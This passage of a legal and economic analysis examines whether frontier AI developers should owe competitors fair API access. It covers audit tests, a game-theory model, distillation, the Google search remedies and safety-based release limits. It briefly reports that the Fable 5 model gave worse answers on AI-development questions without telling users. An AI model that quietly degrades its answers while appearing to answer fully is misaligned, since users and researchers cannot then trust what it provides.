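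The developer would then have three duties. It couldn't give its own products materially better service than similar customers get, unless differences in cost or risk explained the gap. If its assistant chose tools or services for users, it would have to record which were eligible, which the assistant picked and whether a commercial deal affected the choice. It would also have to offer similar customers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with a quick way to settle disputes.

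To test the first duty, auditors would send similar requests through the developer's own product and through its API, from the same region and on comparable plans. They could then compare the delay that 95% of requests stay under. Besanson and Celani suggest a gap of more than 15% in long delays or in refusals, measured over a rolling seven days, as an example of a workable threshold. If 95% of requests from the developer's own assistant finished within 2 seconds, a figure above 2.3 seconds for outside customers would exceed that threshold. The developer could then point to a documented, objective reason for the gap, such as its own app running in the same data centre as the model, which saves time without any discrimination.

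The test needs many requests when refusals are rare. If auditors sent 10,000 requests each way and counted 100 refusals for the developer's app and 115 for outside customers, the 15% gap could easily be chance. With a million requests each way, the same refusal rates would be strong evidence of a real difference.

Auditors don't need model weights or private user data for this, and the rule doesn't require proof that customers have no alternative. That makes the rule easier to apply than the essential facilities doctrine, but harder to impose through a US court. Besanson and Celani acknowledge that US judges resist broad access duties. Their proposal is closer to the EU's rules for gatekeepers, with regular audits and penalties linked to the developer's inference revenue.

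### When discrimination pays

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, a working paper with the same main title, uses game theory to study when a developer would want to discriminate against competitors. In the game, one developer sells API access to several identical competitors and also runs its own app. Each app's quality depends on the service it gets from the AI model and on its maker's own work. The developer sets the API price and chooses the quality of service for its own app and for its competitors. Consumers then choose an app based on quality, price and personal taste.

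If the developer gives competitors worse service, some of their users move to its own app. But some competitors also stop buying API access. The gap between the service it gives itself and the service it gives them is:

gap = [α × m × S × (1 − S + s) − p × r × η ÷ q] ÷ γ

The first term is the benefit of taking users, which depends on how much an app's quality relies on the model (α), the developer's profit margin on its own app (m), its market share (S), and each competitor's share (s). The second term is the API revenue at risk, which depends on the API price (p), the probability that a competitor enters the market (r), how strongly that probability responds to service quality (η), and the quality that competitors get (q). The last symbol, γ, measures how quickly the cost of better service rises. Discrimination is profitable when the first term is larger than the second.

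The main result is that a developer has more reason to discriminate when its own app is very profitable, and less when it earns a lot from the API or when competitors would readily leave. Besanson applies this to Anthropic, which earned about 80% of its revenue from business and API customers in early 2026 and so had little to gain from degrading the API to help its consumer chatbot. Its position is different in coding, where its agent, Claude Code, competes with tools such as Cursor and Replit that use the same API. Besanson found no public evidence as of April 2026 that Anthropic gave Claude Code preferential treatment.

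In a two-period extension, the developer first offers everyone good service to attract customers, then worsens it once they have built their products around its model. It can worsen service until customers would rather bear the cost of switching than stay. This resembles the Kodak case, where customers had already bought their photocopiers when Kodak cut off parts.

Besanson adds a fourth duty for developers that give their strongest model only to selected partners. These developers would have to publish their reasons, include competitors with a comparable need, and say what must happen before a wider release.

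The model assumes one dominant developer, although several large developers compete for API customers. It also treats all competitors as identical, and its numbers for individual companies depend heavily on judgment. Besanson presents those numbers as a rough comparison of risks, not as measurements.

Even as a rough comparison, the paper's gap figures don't follow from its formula. For Google, the paper sets α at 0.80, m at 0.40, γ at 1 and the number of competitors at 20. Whatever Google's market share, S × (1 − S + s) then can't exceed about 0.26, so the first term is at most 0.08. Subtracting the API revenue at risk makes the gap smaller still, yet the paper reports 0.27. It also lists Google and OpenAI as meeting a condition that requires a measured gap, while noting that nobody has systematically measured one. The paper's estimate that discrimination costs society $35 billion to $95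 billion a year isn't based on measured losses either, because it multiplies numbers of users by an assumed loss of roughly $8 to $25 each.

Auditors can still use the basic trade-off between app profits and API revenue to decide where to look first, but it doesn't show that any developer is discriminating.

### Customers that became competitors

Some developers have openly restricted competitors' access to their models. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the coding company Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners.

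Windsurf replied that it had wanted to pay for the full capacity and that the short notice would hurt its users. It looked for capacity from other suppliers, promoted Google's Gemini and let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts. The sale to OpenAI fell through, and Cognition, another coding company, bought Windsurf in July. Claude soon returned to the product.

That August, *Wired* reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard in the industry and that it was disappointed, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

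A duty modelled on the search licence would treat these disputes differently. Windsurf would have had a strong complaint, because Anthropic publicly attributed the cutoff to Windsurf's likely new owner and a lack of capacity, not a breach of contract. OpenAI would first have had to show that it hadn't broken a valid term. If its engineers had only compared the two models, a duty should protect them. If they had used Claude to help build GPT-5, OpenAI's claim would depend on whether the duty allowed Anthropic to ban that use.

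Anthropic seems to have extended this policy in 2026. In January VentureBeat reported that employees of Elon Musk's xAI had lost access to Claude through Cursor. An xAI co-founder told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors.

The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 is more revealing because, according to 卜, the model gave worse answers to some questions about AI development without telling users. Researchers called this anticompetitive and said it kept them from assessing the model fairly. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible, but continued to refuse requests that its system flagged. It said it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using the model to create serious security risks.

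The 15% test in Neutral Inference would probably have missed this, because a bad answer can arrive as quickly as a good one. Auditors would also have to compare the answers, for example by giving the same programming problems to the developer's own product and to the API and counting how many each solved. A duty to report changes, like the one for Google's ad auction, would help too. A developer could still refuse some requests for safety reasons, but it would have to say so.

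Customers may also blame discrimination for ordinary problems. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had gotten worse, and some suspected that Anthropic had moved compute to newer models. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson notes that changes in demand or normal capacity limits could have had the same effect, and that only repeated measurements could settle it.

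Some customers worry less about losing access to a model than about its developer launching a product that competes with theirs. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Design, which many in the industry saw as a challenge to its partner Figma, the design software company. Figma's chief executive, Dylan Field, said publicly that Anthropic had not been consistently candid. A model-access duty shouldn't stop a developer from launching such a product, since that gives customers another choice, but it could bar the developer from giving its own product better service than it gives a customer like Figma.

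### How API access can transfer a model's abilities

A competitor can distill a model through its API without seeing the weights. The competitor collects or writes a large set of prompts, sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers. After discarding answers that look wrong, it trains its own model to predict the rest, one token at a time. Its model learns to produce similar answers, including some of the steps the stronger model used to solve the problems.

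DeepSeek showed this with its own models in January 2025. It trained an open model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its much larger R1 model. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that learned by trial and error, without R1's examples.

Distillation doesn't transfer all of a model's abilities. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Distillation works best when the student model is already capable and the examples cover the skill it needs. A competitor can save much of the cost of discovering good solutions, but it still has to build or obtain a model and pay to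 train it.

A volume cap would do little to prevent this. If the firm with 100 million queries had the same number of model requests, its first-year allowance would be 40 million requests, enough for fifty sets of examples the size of DeepSeek's.

The US government now treats distillation as a security issue. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) reports that in talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap,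 while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Both governments have a point. Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and it isn't illegal in itself. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission, often through accounts that hide who is behind them.

Developers mainly rely on contracts to stop customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. OpenAI's terms forbid this, and Google has a similar rule for its Gemini API. Anthropic's commercial terms go further and forbid customers to use its service to build any competing product or service, which includes training a competing model.

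### Allowing competition without copying

A duty to supply competitors would achieve little if the developer could still enforce a ban on competing products. A maker of coding tools could get access to Claude and immediately breach that ban, because its tool competes with Claude Code. The duty would therefore have to override the ban, but it could leave a narrower ban on training in place.

The search licence lets a competitor use Google's results to take users away from Google, but not scrape them, index them or use them to train a language model. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia discussed the training restriction only in a footnote because the plaintiffs weren't asking for that right. Such restrictions are normal in the business. Microsoft, for example, forbids Yahoo to use Bing's results for training algorithms or for reverse engineering.

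For AI models the boundary is harder to draw. Consider a coding company that sends customers' requests to a frontier model and records which suggestions they accept. It could use these records in several ways:

| What the company does with the answers | Should an access duty protect it? |
|---|---|
| Shows them to its customers | Yes; this is the purpose of the access |
| Compares the model's test scores with its own model's | Yes; buyers and safety researchers need comparisons |
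| Learns which kinds of request to send to which model | Probably; it learns little about how the model solves them |
| Trains a small model to recognise spam or sort requests | Perhaps; the result doesn't compete with the frontier model |
| Uses the model to grade its own model's answers during training | Probably not; the grades can transfer ability even if it copies no text |
| Trains a competing model on the accepted suggestions | No; this is distillation |

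A court could write these rules into a licence, but they would be hard to enforce. The first and last uses can begin with the same request and differ only in what the company does with the answer on its own computers. The developer can look for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of prompts that cover every topic in a mathematics course, but an ordinary education app might send similar prompts.

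Limits on individual accounts don't solve the problem either. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look modest for a business customer.

The case also suggests that an access duty might add less risk than developers fear. A company that uses false accounts doesn't need a legal right to get access. A competitor that applied for a licence would have to identify itself, and could be required to keep records of its training data and let auditors inspect them. If it broke the rules, it would lose its licence and could face a claim for damages.

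Still, the search licence is less reassuring here than it seems. If a competitor secretly stores a million of Google's search results, many will soon be out of date, and it still won't have a search engine. A million good solutions to programming problems from a frontier model remain useful, and training on them can improve every later answer from the competitor's own model. The frontier model's developer can cut off access after discovering the breach, but it can't easily remove what the competitor's model has learned.

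The terms of a duty could thus allow competition while banning distillation, and audits could make the ban reasonably effective against established companies within a court's jurisdiction. The ban would be much weaker against a company willing to lose its licence once it had collected enough answers. A cautious court could start with application developers, which have less reason to train a frontier model, and require stronger evidence before extending the duty to companies that train such models.

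### Competition for API customers

The case against any duty is that developers already have good reasons to sell to one another's customers. Besanson reports that in April 2026 Anthropic had 32% of the market for business API access, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%. If one of them slowed a customer's requests or withheld a feature, it could lose that customer to the others. Many companies now use software that can send each request to a different model, which makes switching easier.

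Microsoft's behaviour supports this. It had invested heavily in OpenAI and built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, but in March 2026 it made Claude available across much of its office software. Windsurf's experience also partly supports it. Windsurf lost access to a model its users wanted, but it could offer them Gemini and stayed in business.

OpenAI had far fewer options when Google refused to supply search results. Apart from Google, only Microsoft and Brave sold results from their own full search indexes in the United States. Google was also a monopolist that had broken the law, while the evidence on frontier models points to competition.

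Competition protects some customers better than others. The contract-checking company can threaten to switch developers because any of them would want its business. A company that trains its own frontier model is in a weaker position. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict the use of their models to build a competing one, so switching between them wouldn't avoid the restriction. But this company is also the most likely to use access for distillation, and it can run an open-weight model instead.

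A duty to sell access would have drawbacks even if it worked well. Developers might give fewer discounts, delay API access to new models or stop selling their best ones to outsiders. Regulators would have to investigate every unexplained slowdown. These drawbacks are hard to justify while customers can switch and nobody has documented a persistent gap in service.

Regular, independent tests of speed, refusals and answer quality would be much cheaper than a full duty to supply. Coding is the obvious place to start, because model developers compete with many of their own customers there. If tests repeatedly showed that Claude Code got better service than Cursor for the same requests, and Cursor couldn't switch to another model without losing quality, the case for a duty of equal treatment would be much stronger.

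## Deciding who gets access and supervising the duty

When a company must supply its competitors, someone has to decide which of them qualify and check that the company complies. Under the Final Judgment, the plaintiffs do both, with help from the Technical Committee. A similar arrangement would be harder to run for frontier models, because a developer can have good safety reasons to refuse a customer.

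### How a start-up would qualify

Suppose a start-up makes a chatbot that searches the web and wants Google's data to help build its own search index. The chatbot makes the start-up a Competitor under the judgment, but Google has no obligations to it until the plaintiffs certify it as a Qualified Competitor.

The start-up has to meet data security standards, which the Technical Committee recommends and the plaintiffs approve. It must also agree to regular security and privacy audits by the committee. These conditions protect Google's users, whose searches would be stored on the start-up's servers.

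A company seeking access also needs a credible plan to invest and compete "in or with" the markets for general search or search text ads. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia added "or with" deliberately. A chatbot can take users from search engines without being a search engine itself, so its maker might fail a test limited to competition in the search market.

Finally, the start-up must not pose a risk to US national security. The judgment doesn't define such a risk. DeepSeek would probably fail this test, because the US government has accused it of distillation.

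The start-up must apply for certification again every year, a rule Google asked for. Google's lawyer argued that so much valuable data would create enormous "incentives for mischief", and that a company could win certification, drop its plan and keep collecting data. The plaintiffs called yearly renewal "unnecessary red tape" and wanted to investigate only companies that looked suspicious. Judge Mehta sided with Google because an audit usually begins after the harm is done. He expected renewal to be easy for companies such as Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI, whose intention to compete is obvious.

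Yearly renewal can also come too late. Google delivers the index data once, normally within 30 days of certification, so a dishonest company would have all of it about eleven months before its first renewal. Renewal is more useful for user-side data and syndicated results, which Google supplies more than once.

If the plaintiffs reject the start-up, it has no right under the judgment to challenge their decision. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave outsiders only a right to submit complaints, and only about Google's conduct. Google, however, can ask the judge to overrule a recommendation to certify the start-up.

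### Why the plaintiffs decide

Google wanted Judge Mehta to decide whether each applicant had a real plan, adequate security and no links that threatened national security. He refused, saying that the government enforces an antitrust judgment and that the committee exists to help it do so.

He supported this with a line that Google had often quoted from the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *NCAA v. Alston*, a case about benefits for college athletes. The justices warned that courts should never "aspire to the role of central planners", a concern similar to the one in *Trinko* about duties that judges can't supervise. A judge who certified every applicant would be choosing Google's competitors year after year. Under the Final Judgment, the judge steps in only when someone brings him a dispute.

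Letting Google choose who gets access would have been worse, since it would have been selecting its own competitors. Europe gave Google more control over how it shared search data. Tech Policy Press' *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* argues that Google used that control to undermine the remedies, and the strict privacy threshold Google chose in Europe supports this view.

The newer European rules check the recipients of Google's data more closely than they check Google. From January 2027, search engines that license the data must pass external audits. DuckDuckGo objects that nobody outside Google will audit Google's reported figures for its costs and for the data it filters out (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). If Google overstated its costs, competitors could pay too much without knowing it. The US committee, by contrast,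 can inspect both Google's records and the recipients' security.

But the plaintiffs aren't neutral either. In its brief on the wording of the judgment, Google (2025) objected that the plaintiffs' draft gave them "unilateral" control over the privacy and security safeguards for user data. The plaintiffs have spent years trying to weaken Google's position in search, so they may worry more about weak competition than about a leak. The Justice Department also answers to the president, and an undefined national-security test gives it room to favour some companies over others. The weakest part of the design seems to be that a rejected applicant, unlike Google, can't take its objections to the judge.

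### How the Technical Committee works

The federal government, the group of states led by Colorado, and Google each choose one member of the committee. A majority of those three chooses the other two, so the plaintiffs' two members can outvote Google's. The federal government's member chairs the committee. Each side can object to a candidate only for failing to meet the eligibility rules.

Committee members need expertise in fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. Unless the judge makes an exception, they can't work for Google or a competitor in the six months before they join, while they serve, or for a year afterwards. Google pays for the committee and violates the judgment if it doesn't pay promptly.

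The committee can interview Google's employees, copy documents, enter buildings and get reasonable access to any system that employees use. Members who sign a confidentiality agreement can also study Google's source code and algorithms. Suppose the start-up gets certified but suspects that Google sends it worse results than another customer gets. Test queries might reveal a difference, and the code could show whether Google built in the difference or an ordinary experiment caused it.

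The start-up could take this complaint to Google's compliance officer, who has 30 days to resolve or reject it. The start-up could also complain directly to the committee and ask to remain anonymous, which matters if it depends on Google for ads or data. The committee would investigate, meet the compliance officer at least once, and recommend a fix to Google and the plaintiffs.

The committee can't order Google to do anything. The plaintiffs have to ask the judge for an order, and they can use the committee's reports as evidence. The committee reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years, then every six months, and must tell them immediately if it suspects a violation.

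The Microsoft case had a similar committee two decades ago. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's report *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) describes it as instrumental in carrying out those remedies, but notes that the Google committee has a range of new responsibilities.

### Progress since the judgment

Mehta appointed the first three members on 21 January 2026, but they didn't fully start work until 30 March. The lawyers spent much of that time negotiating the members' contracts. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the two sides disagreed in February about the members' workload and pay.

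The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 May, describes a committee that was still setting itself up. It had formed a legal entity, begun hiring staff and picked its last two members, but there was no procedure yet for certifying competitors. The committee couldn't inspect Google's code because Google had sent its first draft of the source-code agreement only on 14 April and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it. In early April the committee had asked Google for advice on protecting the confidential information it would receive, and Google had not answered a month later.

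The contract limits took effect without the committee. Google said in February that it had done everything needed to comply with them, and the plaintiffs obtained one of its recent agreements to check this. The plaintiffs also rejected Google's first choice of compliance officer and approved its second, Alphabet's head of enterprise risk management.

The plaintiffs expected competitors to start receiving data and syndicated results in late autumn 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. That was close to Mehta's own estimate. When he set the judgment's six-year term, he allowed a year to get the committee and its procedures ready.

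Google asked the judge for a stay, which would suspend the data and syndication duties during its appeal. MediaPost's *Advocacy Group Blasts Google Bid To Lift Data-Sharing Order* quotes Google's argument that the appeals court should rule before the company has to share users' private searches "without their consent". Google also said that supplying ads to competitors would make fraud harder to detect. The privacy argument has some force, because winning the appeal later couldn't undo the disclosure of those searches to competitors.

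On 7 May, Mehta refused Google's request to stay the judgment because sharing was still months away. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he wrote that nobody yet had a "concrete point of reference" for the harm sharing might cause. He left Google free to ask again and ordered the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so Google will have another chance to stop the sharing just before it begins.

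The next dispute concerned applicants' business plans. Google wanted to check that applicants really intended to compete and weren't just after its data. But a start-up's plan would describe products it hadn't launched and how it meant to take Google's customers. The U.S. Department of Justice and Google's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of 20 May sets out three positions:

| Who proposed it | Who at Google could see an applicant's plan |
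|---|---|
| Google | Its outside lawyers, automatically, but not its in-house lawyers |
| Federal government | Its outside lawyers, if Google believes in good faith that it needs the plan to decide whether to object |
| Colorado-led states | Nobody; the judge could read the plan privately if Google objected |

Mehta chose the federal government's version, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) of 29 May. He thought Google might not need to see the plan of an applicant who obviously intended to compete, and said he would rule on particular plans when a dispute arose.

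Google had also asked for all the outside material the committee considered in making its recommendations. Mehta limited Google to the material the committee had relied on, because companies might otherwise be afraid to speak openly. Some had already asked the plaintiffs whether Google would find out that they had contacted the committee.

Google did better at a hearing on 23 June. Chris May (2026) reports in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* that Mehta thought Google deserved more information about the committee and predicted that future disputes could end "very quickly".

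A second *Joint Status Report* (2026) by the U.S. Department of Justice and Google, filed on 14 August, proposes employment rules for the committee's staff. Like the members, staff can't work for a competitor for a year after leaving, so the two sides drew up a list of competitors that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Being listed doesn't amount to certification, but the rule could make hiring difficult because these companies employ many of the people who understand search and AI best.

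Google has told the court that the plaintiffs want measures beyond what Mehta imagined in his remedies order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

As far as the public record shows, no company has received certification or data. Neither appears in the filings up to mid-August, and there have been no reports since of the 45-day notice that must come first. If sharing starts in early 2027, about five of the judgment's six years will remain.

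### Certifying customers for a frontier model

A law or court order could set up a similar process for companies that want API access to a frontier model, but most of the requirements would need to change.

| Requirement for search data | Possible version for a frontier model | Why it would work differently |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Protection of accounts and access keys | The weights stay with the developer, so the main danger is that an outsider uses the customer's account |
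| Security and privacy audits | Audits of how the customer uses the model | Auditors might have to read prompts from the customer's own users |
| A plan to compete in or with search | A plan for a product or a competing model | A company that plans a competing model has more reason to distill this one |
| No national-security risk | The same test, plus checks on the customer's users | A trustworthy customer can have dangerous users |
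| Yearly renewal | A new check for each much stronger model | A customer may be ready for one model but not for the next |

There would also be far more applicants. The August list names eleven competitors to Google, while a frontier developer may sell API access to thousands of businesses. If each application took one person two working days (an invented figure), eleven would take about a month and five thousand would take roughly 40 years. A certifying body could cope only by limiting its checks to a small group of customers, such as those asking for the most dangerous abilities.

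Someone would also have to run the access duty. Mehta could give the plaintiffs control because they had proved a violation, and courts resolve doubts about a remedy in favour of a government that has done so. There are no such plaintiffs when a developer has broken no law, so Congress would have to choose a certifying body and give it powers to inspect the developer. That body would need to see safety filters and records of refused requests, but seldom the weights, whose theft would do far more damage.

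### Staged and restricted release

AI developers already decide who may use their strongest models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic had earlier limited access to one model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its cyber abilities. In April 2026 it gave the model to a group of organisations that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme instead places fewer restrictions on security work for customers who verify their identity.

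In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, an ability like this is a good reason to be careful about which customers get access.

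Each common restriction addresses a different risk, and each can also hurt a competitor:

| Restriction | Risk it addresses | How it can hurt a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed general release | Attackers get a new ability before filters or defences are ready | The developer can use the model first |
| Access for selected partners | The model reaches people who would misuse it | Partners get a head start over companies left out |
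| Identity checks | Criminals hide behind false accounts | New or foreign companies may struggle to prove who they are |
| Refusals on certain topics | An approved customer, or one of its users, asks for something dangerous | Companies with legitimate work on those topics get worse answers |
| Stored prompts | Misuse is visible only across many requests | The developer could learn about a competitor's product |
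| Exclusion by nationality or country | A hostile government gains the model's abilities | Harmless foreign customers lose access too |

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

Suppose a security company uses a frontier model to find flaws in its customers' software. The model's developer launches a competing tool, then builds a stronger model and uses it in that tool. The developer refuses to sell the security company access to the stronger model, saying that attackers could misuse it. The developer may believe this and also be glad to hold back a competitor, so asking whether the safety reason is sincere isn't enough.

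The developer's treatment of other customers is better evidence. If a bank with similar security gets access and the security company doesn't, the refusal looks like a pretext. The suspicion is stronger if the developer wrote down its safety concerns only after the security company applied, or if anyone with a credit card can get the same ability through the developer's own tool. A reviewer should also ask whether a narrower restriction would have been enough, such as blocking one type of request instead of the whole model.

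By these standards, Anthropic's pause doesn't look like an attack on a particular competitor, since it applies to the general public. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it in AI. The company's limits on Fable 5's answers about AI development are harder to defend, because they mainly affected people who build or study AI, and Anthropic at first concealed them. That would justify asking Anthropic for its records, though it doesn't prove a pretext.

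### Who should judge a refusal

One option is to let the developer decide first and have someone review the decision. The developer can see an attack in its own logs and respond within minutes, which no outside body could do. The suspension clause in Google's search licence takes the same approach.

A developer can lose the review and still get what it wanted. If the security company regains access after six months, its customers may already have moved to the developer's tool. A rule could reduce this problem by making the developer give a written reason on the first day, prove it within a couple of weeks and pay compensation if the reason was false. The rule could also let the developer block only the disputed ability during the review and require it to keep the rest of the service running.

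If the reviewer is a judge, the worry about central planners applies again. A judge is poorly placed to decide whether a filter should refuse 1% or 3% of security questions, and would have to decide again for the next model. But judges often decide whether a company treated two similar customers differently and whether its explanation is honest, so a duty limited to those questions would be much easier to supervise.

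An outside body could instead certify customers in advance, as the plaintiffs do in the search case. This would take the choice away from a company that profits from refusing, and one certificate could cover every developer. Certification would suit cyber abilities best, because it is relatively easy to identify the legitimate users, such as security companies, software makers, and operators of power grids and hospitals.

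Speed is a strong argument against having a body certify customers. Ten months after the search judgment took effect, there was still no sign of a certified competitor, and Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 in roughly half that time. A body that reviewed customers again for every important model would fall behind, while one that didn't would be relying on old evidence. The body would also hold great power over the industry, because it could decide which companies get to sell products based on the best models. Mehta avoided becoming a central planner by giving certification to the plaintiffs, but somebody still has to choose which companies get help.

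The remaining option is to make the developer apply the same restrictions to its own products. If it considers a model too dangerous for the security company's tool, it can't put the model in its own tool either. It would then lose sales by making a false safety claim. This extends the equal treatment in Neutral Inference from speed and price to safety rules, and auditors could test compliance in the same way.

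The same model can be safer in one product than in another. The developer's own tool might scan only software that the customer has proved it owns, and hide the details an attacker would need. A customer with API access could build a tool without those protections. If the same rule applied to both tools, the developer would have to withhold a useful product or release a dangerous one. The duty should therefore let the developer treat them differently if it says which protection justifies the difference and gives access to any customer that adopts an equivalent one.

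Equal treatment is also hard to apply to work inside the company. A developer has to use an unreleased model to test its filters, so banning internal use would make release less safe. But if its engineers also spend months using the model to write code or build the next one, they gain an advantage that customers can't get. Amodei said that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. This limits Anthropic's advantage, but only slightly if customers have to wait much longer.

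Of the three, equal treatment is the best starting point, because it discourages developers from refusing access on a pretext and doesn't require anyone to approve thousands of customers. The developer should still be able to act alone in an emergency, as long as experts with access to its logs review the decision within days. Advance certification makes sense only for a few abilities, such as advanced hacking, where a mistake about one customer could harm many people.

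## Why compute cannot be shared like data

Google can give ten competitors copies of its index data and still use the data itself. But if a cloud company lets a competitor use one of its chips for an hour, nobody else can use the chip during that hour. Economists therefore call chip time rivalrous and data non-rivalrous. Sharing data may reduce Google's lead, but Google can still answer its own users' searches, whereas a company that has to share compute may have to turn its own users away.

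Live search results also use servers, but the Final Judgment has no rule for whose queries get priority when Google's servers are full. Such a rule is hardly needed, because competing search engines together handle only about a ninth as many queries as Google. Even if they all sent Google the full 40% of their queries allowed in the first year, its load would rise by only about 4%, though chatbots would add to that.

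An AI developer's competitors can be as large as the developer itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic 1.19 million. It also estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute that year to serve users. If Anthropic had to handle 40% of that work, it would need about 350,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 30% of all the compute it had, assuming the two companies' models need similar amounts of compute.

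A model API combines both kinds of input. Any number of people can use the same weights, but every answer takes chip time. Users can share a chip up to a point. Much of the work in producing a token is moving the weights from the chip's memory to its processors, and software can do this once for a whole batch of requests, so one more request takes little extra chip time while the batch has room. But each conversation also takes up memory, and once the memory is full, the next user has to wait or the developer has to find another chip.

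Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, because training is expensive and each extra answer costs very little. They suggested that regulators might treat the leading developers like public utilities and guarantee customers equal access. Developers can fulfil that duty at little cost while they have spare chips, but when every chip is busy, the cost of an answer includes the value of whatever the chip would otherwise have done.

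### Answers, rented chips and sold chips

A duty to share compute could mean three things. The first is a duty on the model's developer to serve answers through an API. The developer can move work between chips as demand changes, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Cloud companies also use their chips to sell some of these models through their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may have no operational control over those chips. If a court ordered the developer to serve a competitor, the developer might not be able to free the chips to do it.

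A duty to rent out chips would fall on the cloud companies. It would help competitors more, because they could run or train any model they liked. The order would also have to be more detailed. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, with fast connections between them, so 2,000 chips scattered over ten data centres or free only at night wouldn't be enough. Some companies already rent to competitors by choice. For example, SpaceX, which develops its own AI models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

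A duty to sell chips would fall on a designer such as Nvidia. A court can end an API licence or a rental and the owner gets the capacity back, but a sale is permanent. The buyer would also need a building and electricity to run the chips. Nvidia doesn't make its own chips, so an order to supply one buyer would take chips from another until its manufacturers expanded production.

### What 2,000 chips would cost their owner

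Suppose a company owns 10,000 chips and uses 9,000 of them, and a court orders it to rent 2,000 to competitors. The company can supply 1,000 idle chips but has to take the other 1,000 from its own work. If running a chip for an hour costs $1 and earns $4, the company loses $3 in profit for each hour that a chip is taken from that work.

| Cost of supplying 2,000 chips for one hour | |
|---|---|
| Running 2,000 chips at $1 | $2,000 |
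| Lost profit on 1,000 displaced chips at $3 | $3,000 |
| Total | $5,000 |
| Average per supplied chip | $2.50 |

A marginal-cost price like the one for Google's data would recover only $1 of that $2.50. The definition used by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia covers only direct costs, which don't appear to include lost profit. Excluding lost profit makes little difference for a dataset, because a copy takes up nothing Google needs. For chips, it would cost the owner $3,000 an hour, or about $26 million a year.

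The average cost also depends on how many of its chips the owner is using. If it used only 8,000, it could supply 2,000 without displacing anything, and the average cost would be $1. If it used all 10,000, every supplied chip would also displace $3 of profit, raising the average to $4. A regulator that fixed one price for the year would set it too high or too low most of the time.

The price also affects whether the owner buys more chips. Suppose the duty covers 20% of the owner's capacity, so the owner has to supply two of every ten chips it adds. The table compares three prices.

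| Price per supplied hour | Owner's total hourly profit ($27,000 before the duty) | Average hourly profit on a new chip, before the cost of buying it ($3.00 without the duty) |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $24,000 | $2.40 |
| $2.50 | $27,000 | $2.70 |
| $4.00 | $30,000 | $3.00 |

If a new chip costs $2.60 an hour to buy and house over its life, the owner would buy it without the duty, but not if the owner had to supply a fifth of its capacity at $1. The $2.50 price compensates the owner for existing chips but still lowers the return on new ones, because half of the chips first supplied were idle and the new ones wouldn't be. A duty to supply a fixed number of chips would avoid this problem, at least until owners expected the number to rise.

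A price of $1 would attract start-ups but threaten independent cloud companies, which have to pay for their chips and can't match a price that excludes that cost. Brave made the same objection to cheap search results. The order would also need to ban resale, because a start-up could rent chips at $1 and resell them at the market price. At $4 the start-up gets no discount, but it may still value a guaranteed supply during a shortage.

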